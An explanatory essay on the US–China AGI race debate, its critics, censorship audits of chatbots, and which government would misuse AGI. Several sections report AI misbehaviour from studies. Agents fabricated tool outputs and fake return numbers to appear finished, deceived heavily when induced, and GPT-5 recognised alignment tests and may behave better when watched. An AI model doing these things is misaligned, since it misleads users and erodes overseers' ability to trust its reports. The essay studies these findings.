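# Would a Chinese AGI Be Worse Than an American One? The National-Security View of the AI Race and Its Critics

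## What is the claim, and how did it become the usual view in Washington?

Many American officials and heads of AI companies hold that the United States must build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does, because a Chinese AGI would be worse for the world. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked whether anyone had written a justification for that assumption. The post appeared in April 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of advanced AI. Tomás B. complained that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, all seem to treat it as an axiom that an AGI under the US government (USG) would be better than one under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Tomás B. is a citizen of neither country and wanted to know what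 life would be like for a foreigner under each.

In the post, Tomás B. also doubted the national-security framing of AI, which treats AI development mainly as a contest between states that one's own state must win to be safe, but set that doubt aside for the sake of the question. Many other people object to the framing, and their objections make up a good part of the dispute.

### The basic terms

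AGI is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Definitions vary. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) require the system to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Amodei finds the term imprecise and prefers "powerful AI". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. Some researchers expect only a short interval between AGI and superintelligence, because an AI that can do AI research could help build a better successor, which could then do the same. They call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion.

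Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. An AI that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned in this sense, so an aligned AGI is not necessarily a good one. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. Most of these writers use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which refers to "complete world domination."

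### The argument for racing

To race to AGI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the phrase, is to let one goal drive one's decisions about advanced AI: to speed up and get there before anyone else. Two policies follow. A racing state avoids rules that would slow its own developers, and it tries to slow its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they reconstruct the case for it with some care, on four premises:

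1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gains that advantage.
4. Some other actor is already racing to AGI, or is likely to start.

The premise about feasibility makes the argument urgent, since few people would reorganise national policy around a technology that was a century away. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that the estimated dates have quickly moved closer, that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and that a few believe it is already here.

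AGI is supposed to produce dominance in stages. First it automates most or all labour, including scientific labour. Large numbers of AGI systems working together then speed up economic growth and invention, and a state with a far stronger economy and far better technology uses both to gain military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the racing view depends on this sequence. They point out that a race has a finish line, which is why there is no such thing as a GDP race. If AGI brought great benefits without dominance, a country that came second would lose some income and influence but could still catch up.

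To say that someone "controls" AGI also assumes that it can be controlled. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion on advanced AI into three schools. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first state or company with superintelligence to overpower the rest. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" largely agree with them about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its operators will be able to keep it under control. If the operators cannot, it makes little difference which country built the system, and the question on LessWrong has no practical interest.

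Many advocates of racing admit this danger but argue that an aligned AGI would cure diseases and raise living standards, and that each year of delay postpones those benefits. They also argue that slowing AI down would slow alignment research, because researchers learn more about aligning powerful systems by studying them and hope to use them as research assistants. The prospect of an intelligence explosion adds to the pressure to race, because a small lead at the start of one could become very large within months.

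Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show that a person who accepts all this sees the two powers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off. Their payoffs are illustrative, and only the order matters. If both states hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back does better by racing (4 instead of 3), and so does a state that expects its rival to race (2 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves reject this picture, arguing that racing carries much greater risks than the payoffs reflect and that one state's conduct affects whether the other races at all.

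### Good for America, or good for everyone

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish two claims that politicians tend to conflate. The first is that racing serves the interests of the nation that races. The second is that a particular nation morally ought to race, because its victory would be much better for the world.

The self-interested claim does not depend on comparing American and Chinese values. A foreign state able to dominate everyone else is a grave threat to one's own country, whatever its constitution or its leaders' promises. An official in Beijing could therefore accept all four premises unchanged and conclude that China must race. On this reasoning, Americans have reason to want an American victory and Chinese citizens have reason to want a Chinese one, while a Brazilian, a Kenyan or Tomás B. has no reason to want either.

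Only the moral claim requires showing that an American AGI would be better than a Chinese one. Its defenders usually argue that liberal democracies are substantially less likely to use overwhelming power for bad ends. A liberal democracy with that power might leave other countries mostly alone, or it might spread and entrench liberal democracy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum aim their criticism at the self-interested version because it assumes less, and they think the same objections undermine the moral one. Supporters of the race, however, use the moral version when they address the rest of the world. To establish it, they have to show that the American outcome is better by enough to outweigh whatever danger the race adds.

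### How the view took hold

American officials were worried about Chinese AI before they were worried about AGI. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and many people in Washington took it to mean that China intended to overtake the United States. Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence the following year, and in 2021 the commissioners reported that the United States was not prepared to compete or to defend itself in an age of AI. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Most of this debate concerned industry, surveillance and weapons. The idea that AGI alone might settle the whole contest was still a specialist interest, more common among AI researchers and philosophers than among defence officials.

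*The Free World Must Prevail* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a chapter of a longer work published that June, reportedly helped bring this view into American policy circles. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give a military advantage comparable perhaps only to nuclear weapons, and he compared it to the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own in a 100-hour ground war. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

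Aschenbrenner made the moral claim as well as the self-interested one. He argued that a dictator with superintelligence could hold power permanently, because a robotic army and police force would never rebel. He wrote that his fear did not rest merely on the idea that "our values are better". He trusted free societies because they can discover and correct their mistakes, and he said he did not know the CCP's intentions. He was not simply an enthusiast for speed, since he also wanted a lead for safety reasons. He reasoned that a country two years ahead could stop for six months to check its systems, but a country two months ahead could not.

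Four months later Amodei put the view more mildly in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, and he worried that better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", a term he took from a then forthcoming RAND Corporation paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to the same hardware. It would use its lead for military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy, until even its worst adversaries preferred accepting the bargain to competing. Amodei wanted democracies to have the stronger position so that they would not be overpowered and so that they could prevent human-rights abuses inside authoritarian countries.

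The proposal reached Congress within weeks. On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), whose job is to monitor the national-security implications of the two countries' economic relationship, submitted its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) begins with a call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted Congress to provide multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense to give the AI industry a "DX" rating, the highest priority for military supplies. They defined AGI as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which most specialists would call superintelligence. The wording makes the prize sound larger and does not address how an American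 government would control such a system.

Under Donald Trump the race became declared policy. In July 2025 the White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) under the heading "Winning the Race". In a statement at the front, Trump called it a "national security imperative" to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to Asia Times, the plan contained more than 90 federal policy actions. It opened by comparing the AI race to the space race and predicting that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. The White House also wanted to spread American AI systems, hardware and standards abroad and turn the current lead into "an enduring global alliance".

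Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the plan as an example of the racing view, though it fits their definition loosely. A contest over standards, exports and the size of an industry has no set end, and a country can stay in second place for decades without falling under anyone's rule. American officials have tended to use "race" both for this long commercial rivalry and for a rush to build a machine that would end all rivalry, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

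By September 2026 the argument had become a stock reply to calls for caution. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for a slower pace, though Anthropic's Amodei still urged democracies to keep their lead as large as possible. A group of Democratic lawmakers wanted the House to delay its recess and pass safeguards. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes three leading Republicans in response. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed regulations into law the United States "will lose the race to China", which he called a threat to every American. Senator Ted Cruz said of killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots." On 14 September Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

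Each of the three relied on a different part of the argument. Trump asserted the premise about dominance. Johnson concluded that a country in a race should not slow its own developers, and companies argue the same when they lobby against particular rules. Cruz came closest to the question asked on LessWrong, because he granted for the sake of argument that the technology might be lethal and still preferred the American version. He gave no reason in that remark, and an American could share his preference out of self-interest alone. The three did not speak for everyone in Washington, as the Democrats' appeal to Johnson shows. But Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told CBS News that American leaders do see risk in AI, and that their chief concern when they think about AI and China is technological competition.

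### Four answers in dispute

Many people who have thought about the comparison conclude that an American lead is better. Several who replied to Tomás B. pointed to American courts, elections, a free press and a larger community of safety researchers, and to the CCP's record in Hong Kong and Xinjiang. One of them added that the more realistic choice is between an American AGI with a Chinese one 6 to 12 months behind and an American AGI with a Chinese one 3 to 6 months behind, since hardly anyone ever gets to choose between AGI in America and AGI in China. If so, anyone who favours the United States has to show what a few extra months of lead are worth.

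Others see little difference between a Chinese and an American AGI, or cannot tell which would be worse. Tomás B. thought it far from obvious which side to cheer for, and considered China's governing class more intelligent than America's. Another commenter expected the CCP to share the wealth from AGI more equally than the United States, where the commenter thought billionaires would keep the gains. A third replied that Xi Jinping has spoken against "welfarism" and that American voters can at least change course every four years.

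A third group worries more about the race itself than about who wins it. In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) called Amodei's entente a "suicide race". He argued that the winner of an ordinary arms race at least gains something over the loser, but that this race would end in disaster for both countries whichever finished first, because engineers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race: a rival may overtake, the competition may start a war, or humanity may lose control of the machines. People who hold this view can still prefer an American AGI to a Chinese one, while believing that hurrying to build it makes a third, much worse outcome more likely.

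Finally, some writers doubt that there is a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think the world is currently in a race to AGI, though they say the rhetoric has moved in that direction, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. These doubts concern China's intentions. Adherents of what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine have a different doubt. They expect AI to take over much human work without giving any country the means to overpower the rest. If they are right, there would be nothing for either side to win, even if China were trying as hard as it could.

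## Would an AGI carry the values of the country that built it?

The moral case for an American victory depends on an AGI built in the United States acting on American values, and one built in China acting on Chinese values. For that to happen, alignment has to work, so that the system pursues the aims it was given. Those aims also have to be the state's, rather than those of a company, a faction or the drafters of a written charter. And the people who run the state have to hold the values their country professes.

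Someone who gives each of these a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all three together about a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a person can be fairly confident in every step and still think the conclusion unlikely. The odds may also differ between the two countries.

### If alignment fails

Developers shape an AI's aims indirectly, by training a model on an enormous body of text and then rewarding it for answers and actions that human or automatic graders prefer. Any unintended aims come from accidents of this process, such as a habit that was rewarded because the graders missed what was wrong with it. Developers in Hangzhou and San Francisco use much the same process on overlapping text, and both reward a model for writing a program that works. The builder's nationality is therefore a poor guide to a misaligned AGI's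 aims.

Current Chinese and American AI systems already fail in similar small ways. *AgentDecept* (2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools. In one task, GLM 5.3 FlashX, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to return an Amazon purchase. It made up the tools' outputs and the return numbers, although the log showed errors and no successful return. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deceived, they also mostly falsified information. A likelier cause than political doctrine is that training rewarded all three models for seeming to finish the job.

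Alignment could also fail only in part, leaving a system that ignores its instructions but keeps a general outlook absorbed from its training text. One reply to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* argued that this favours the United States, because American models are trained by default on a long written record of rights and self-government. But Chinese developers can train on that record too, and American models have been trained on Chinese state media. Nationality may still affect how likely alignment is to fail, because that depends on how much care each country's developers take over safety.

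### Whose values would the system get?

Tomás B. asked what it would mean for an AGI to be aligned with "Democracy", "Marxism with Chinese characteristics" or "the American Constitution". No developer trains a model on any of these as such. In the United States, companies decide what their models should value, and some publish the instructions. In January 2026, Anthropic released a long "constitution" for its Claude models, under which they should be honest, avoid serious harm, support human oversight and refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. OpenAI's Model Spec places OpenAI's own rules above conflicting instructions from business customers and users, and models are meant to take an objective point of view by default. Neither document includes an instruction to serve the American government.

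A government could take over a leading project before it reached AGI and replace such a document with its own orders. The government would have a motive, because a company and a state can want different things. The Pentagon and Anthropic, for example, have clashed over military uses of Claude.

The Chinese government's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites subversion of state power, undermines national unity or damages the country's image, along with discrimination, obscenity and false information. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Because they regulate what a service produces, a company can meet many of the requirements by filtering what its chatbot displays. That filtering doesn't determine what the same model would do if it controlled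 a factory or an army of robots.

The US government also has preferences about the values of AI models. Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 25* notes that the White House's AI Action Plan has a section on making frontier AI protect free speech and "American values". The plan recommends that federal agencies buy only from developers whose models are free of top-down ideological bias. An American company that disagrees can give up the federal contract and still sell to everyone else, whereas a Chinese company that ignores the content rules cannot lawfully offer its chatbot to the Chinese public. A Chinese AGI is therefore more likely than an American one to share its government's aims.

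Whether an AGI that obeyed its country's rulers would be good or bad depends on what those rulers believe, and official language is a poor guide to their beliefs. China's twelve core socialist values include democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law, and its constitution promises freedom of speech. If a Chinese and an American AGI each took its country's professed values literally, the two might be hard to tell apart. Defenders of an American lead are comparing how the two governments interpret those words. The same test applies to the United States, where an AGI that obeyed a president would carry the president's values, whether or not they matched the Constitution's.

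### What do current models show?

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic comparison, and it infers models' opinions from their descriptions of people instead of asking for them directly. The researchers asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, using prompts as simple as "Tell me about Edward Snowden," in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported. In a new conversation, they gave the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They then averaged the scores for each of 61 tags, such as support for the European Union or for nationalisation.

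The models differed by region. Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The people whom the American models treated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists. Those whom the Chinese models treated much more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with some exceptions.

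This comparison combines the effects of the question's language and the model's home region, which shifted judgments in much the same way. Models from the same country also differed widely. Compared with xAI's Grok, Google's Gemini was more favourable towards figures associated with equality and sustainability, and less favourable towards those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Of the Chinese models, Baidu's leaned towards China and Russia, and Alibaba's Qwen towards the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was serving its home market while Alibaba was aiming at international users. They did not try to establish causes, since most companies disclose too little about how they build their models.

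Audits of censorship find a sharper national difference. Noels and colleagues (2025) counted refusals and omissions in the answers of 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models to questions about political figures. They found some censorship everywhere, mostly tailored to the provider's domestic audience. The China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that early versions of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at least tried to match the depth of ChatGPT's answers on sensitive subjects, but that the May 2025 version, R1-0528, often recited slogans. Two months later, Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, tested five leading Chinese chatbots on false claims that Beijing promotes and found that they failed to give accurate information 60% of the time. They counted "Taiwan is a part of China" among the false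 claims, so their figure includes positions in a sovereignty dispute as well as errors of fact.

The American government runs its own tests, which the Action Plan assigned to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models it tested. Its later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, includes a "CCP alignment score", the average share of the party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, level with DeepSeek's R1-0528, but only 7% in English and lower in Spanish and Arabic.

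CAISI has an interest in the outcome. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". The score also counts only CCP narratives, so it doesn't measure whether American models repeat their own government's. But independent auditors have found the same pattern. Kimi's drop from 26% in Chinese to 7% in English suggests that it isn't committed to communism, since a conviction would presumably appear in both languages.

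The bias also appears in answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, a study by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, tested Chinese models with questions about human rights, opposition movements and ethnic minorities outside China. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to CCP messaging in about one in three answers and DeepSeek in about one in four, sometimes without mentioning the country in the question. Significant insertions of party framing rose from 24% of answers in English to 59% in Mandarin. A filter that blocked forbidden subjects would not produce this pattern, so the training appears to have affected more than the subjects the censors care about most.

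American models have absorbed some of the same material. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces Chinese state media into a public collection of training text and tests its effect. Osmonbekov (2026) gives the figures in *Fortune*. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with almost no Chinese state media in its training data, and trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted news items. Nearly 80% of the time, the retrained model's answers were friendlier to Beijing than the original's. After 64,000 items, it described China as a democracy, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

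Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. These models are now old, and the study gives no evidence that Beijing set out to manipulate them. State media are simply plentiful and free in Chinese, while many independent publications are banned or paywalled.

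*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from the Oversight Board that Meta created to review its content decisions, found a related problem in American products. The study tested ten commercial models from six companies with requests for material critical of various governments. By Osmonbekov's account, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws, such as China and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of requests about freer countries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five protest flyers against Donald Trump and refused all five against Xi Jinping. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests. On this narrow matter, an American model can restrict criticism of Xi more than criticism of Trump, but the results depend heavily on the company.

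A model's country of origin explains even less about its answers on subjects other than Chinese politics. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan asked a range of models which responses they preferred in more than 400 international crises. DeepSeek was significantly more hawkish than GPT-4o, but so were Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen2 and a small Llama model from Meta.

### Does training in censorship teach deception?

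Some people who worry about Chinese AI argue, on grounds that don't depend on politics, that China's content rules could make loss of control more likely. Rewarding a model for denying things that its training data plainly contain gives it practice in saying what it has reason to think false. A more capable successor might use the same skill to hide its own aims.

Much censorship consists of refusing to answer, which is no more a lie than refusing to explain how to make methamphetamine. But some of it involves false statements. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. If the argument is right, models trained to give such answers will also deceive more often, or more skilfully, about matters unrelated to China.

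Sceptics have cited a comparison of open-weight models in which GLM-5, from Z.ai, had the lowest deception rate, at 14.5%. The only American models tested, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, had rates of 46.77% and 58.65%. Two models from one company are too few to represent a country, and other tests reverse the order. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), an automatic monitor flagged 8–15% of answers from a model labelled "OSS", apparently from the same OpenAI family, when nobody had told it to deceive, compared with 52–64% of DeepSeek-R1's answers. Qwen and GLM had rates similar to R1's. The results for Chinese models still varied, and the monitor seldom flagged DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one of the two question sets.

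Newer benchmarks don't support a simple national ranking either. *Four Bridges* (2026) uses a game for several AI agents in which one model has information that it can share honestly or misrepresent. Each model played that role 49 times. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 90% of its games, GPT-5.6 Luna in 49% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6%. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 deceived in 78%, which is statistically indistinguishable from Sol's rate. Because two models from the same American company differed by more than 80 percentage points, nationality seems to explain little of the variation.

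Results also change with the task. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tests seven models on software work and scores active and passive deception separately. GPT-5.5 had the lowest active rate, 2.50%, but a passive rate of 44.17%. Gemini-3.5-Flash, an American model, had the highest active rate (90.83%), and Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, had the highest passive rate (99.17%).

*DecepEval* (2026) also tests how models respond to temptation. It runs each task twice with the same failures at the same points, once under neutral conditions and once with an inducement to deceive. The table gives deception rates for four of the nine models, with the neutral rate before the induced one.

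| Model | Developer's country | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 2.20% → 36.80% | 1.60% → 31.70% | 1.50% → 47.81% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | US | 4.50% → 45.50% | 11.06% → 27.34% | 5.50% → 84.70% |
| Grok 4.5 | US | 6.00% → 54.80% | 4.86% → 40.05% | 3.09% → 99.64% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | China | 4.91% → 27.09% | 2.18% → 10.65% | 33.10% → 94.00% |

When given an inducement to deceive, GLM deceived less than the three American models in tool use and coding. Without an inducement, it was by far the most deceptive of the four on long tasks. Selected results could therefore make either country's models look worse. Terra almost never deceived in *Four Bridges*, but here it did so in 84.70% of long tasks when given an inducement.

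These benchmarks all measure how often a model deceives, but the argument about censorship is at least as much about how well it deceives. LieCraft, a hidden-role game that sceptics also cite, comes closer to testing that skill. Claude 3.7 deceived better than GPT-4o, which deceived better than any of the Chinese models. But those models are old, and the American ones may have done better because they were more capable in general.

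A fair test would train one copy of a model to censor and another on neutral material, then compare the two on tasks unrelated to politics. Waight and colleagues used nearly that design with Llama, but they measured friendliness to Beijing rather than honesty. Comparisons between finished products cannot isolate the effect of censorship, because the products also differ in size, age and the rest of their training. Censorship may still teach models to deceive, but the benchmarks do not support that idea.

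### From a chatbot's answers to an AGI's conduct

Many studies of AI values give a model a questionnaire. Buyl and colleagues say they avoided this because models answer direct questions about values inconsistently, and small changes in wording or in the order of the options can change the result. Their method is closer to ordinary use, but it still measures how a model writes about Edward Snowden. A model can write about him in a balanced way without having a settled aim that would guide it if it ran a ministry. *DecepEval* shows that a model's conduct can change quickly when its incentives change.

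A capable model may also recognise when it is being tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 showed in 14% of samples that it knew its alignment was being evaluated. The company could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in tests than it would elsewhere. This problem is likely to grow with capability, so good answers from an AGI would be weaker evidence of its values than the same answers from a chatbot.

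A model's present values are not permanent either. Albergotti reports that a model distilled from DeepSeek's (trained on its outputs) acknowledged the Uyghur detentions that the original had denied. But Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence campaigns, found in its testing for *Guided Intelligence* that developers struggled to remove the party's guidance from Chinese models they had built on. The outcome probably depends on how a developer retrains the model and how hard it tries. An AGI would be trained later and perhaps quite differently, and whoever controlled it could retrain it.

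The censorship audits are much better evidence about the two governments than about any future AGI. Beijing has got private companies to change what their models tell the public about history, minorities and foreign politics, and in at least one well-documented case the companies have come to comply more strictly. Washington has so far relied mostly on its power as a customer to influence AI companies. A government that already shapes what chatbots say would have an obvious use for a system that could also do the work of a censor or police officer.

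## Which government would be likelier to misuse an AGI it controlled?

If alignment succeeds and an AGI does whatever its government tells it to do, the danger comes from the people who give the orders. They could use it to persecute their own citizens, coerce other countries or make themselves impossible to remove from office. Whether they do so depends on what they want and who can stop them. People who favour an American lead can base their case solely on American leaders being easier to stop, without claiming that they are better people than Chinese leaders.

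### The case for American control

An American president who wants to abuse his power has to get past many people who do not work for him. Congress controls the budget, judges can block his orders, and reporters publish what he would rather hide. Governors have their own police and normally command their states' National Guard troops. In December 2025 the Supreme Court declined to let Trump deploy the Guard in Chicago over the governor's objection. Voters can replace the whole House of Representatives every two years and the president every four.

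The CCP's leader faces no comparable check. The party controls judicial appointments, supervises the news media and commands the army. China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term in 2023. Other senior officials may still obstruct him in private, but no Chinese court will overrule him and no newspaper will campaign for his removal.

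A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* added that outsiders would be less likely to hear about reckless decisions in a Chinese project, citing the party's suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19. Another replied that leading AI labs in both countries publish little. That is a fair point about companies, but courts and reporters can also expose what a government is doing with AI.

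### China's record

According to a Fox News opinion piece, China has more than 200 million surveillance cameras, many of them equipped with facial recognition and connected to police networks. In Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs live, the police combined cameras with checkpoints, phone searches and personal records. Human Rights Watch found that police software flagged people for investigation over lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity, and that officials sent some of them to detention camps. Beijing calls the camps vocational training centres. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

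The Hong Kong crackdown depended much less on technology. Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020, and in November 2024 a court sent 45 democracy activists to prison over an unofficial primary election. The case is evidence of what the party wants because it shows how the party treats peaceful opponents once it can remove them.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) tested whether facial recognition and political control reinforce each other. They combined records of almost three million Chinese government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with data on AI companies and local unrest. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after an episode of unrest.

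To test whether the purchases worked, the economists used the weather, which affects how many people protest but not police budgets. Where the authorities had bought more of the technology, weather that usually favours protest led to less of it. In the two years after winning a government contract, the suppliers also produced about 49% more software than before, some of it for commercial customers.

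Facial recognition therefore seems to have helped local officials keep control, and their spending helped the industry improve. Such spending could help the industry in a democracy too, because any large police contract gives a company money and data. The use of the technology to keep control is more worrying when comparing AGIs. Chinese officials responded to discontent by buying a tool for suppressing it, and an AGI would be a much better tool.

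### American uses of AI at home

American agencies also use AI to find people and remove them from the country. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement gave the data company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officers choose whom to deport and track each case until the person is removed. That spring the State Department reportedly began using AI to search foreign students' social media for apparent support for Hamas, so that it could revoke their visas.

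These programmes are far smaller than the one in Xinjiang, and opponents can challenge the policies behind them. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. But the ruling came months after the first arrests, and Congress has done little to prevent similar uses. The Fox News piece, which treats China as a grave threat, points out that no binding federal standard specifies how much human oversight an automated decision about an American requires. It warns that the United States could build the same system of control through thousands of small decisions made for the sake of speed.

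### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented test of American checks on military AI is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic could neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor enforce its terms by technical means.

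In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

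In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to support mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He opposed mass domestic surveillance on principle and did not think existing law ruled it out. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was more limited. He thought they might be critical to national defence, but current models were too unreliable and the necessary safeguards did not exist. An AGI might well be reliable enough, which would leave only his objection about safeguards.

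Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell says in Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) that the military has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he calls illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the dispute was about who should set the limits. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the government's case well. It argues that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Voters also cannot remove the head of a software company. Anthropic replied that it wanted no role in operational decisions and had objected to only two broad categories of use. Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon move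 to another supplier.

Trump and Hegseth did much more than change suppliers. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it, including work unrelated to defence. The Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies began to comply within days. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable risk. Two days later he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

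Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it due process. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld by 2–1 a second designation that Hegseth had made under a different statute.

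Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that both rulings can stand because they apply different statutes. The statute in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the statute in the Washington case covers "any person" and, the majority held, does not require hostile intent. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

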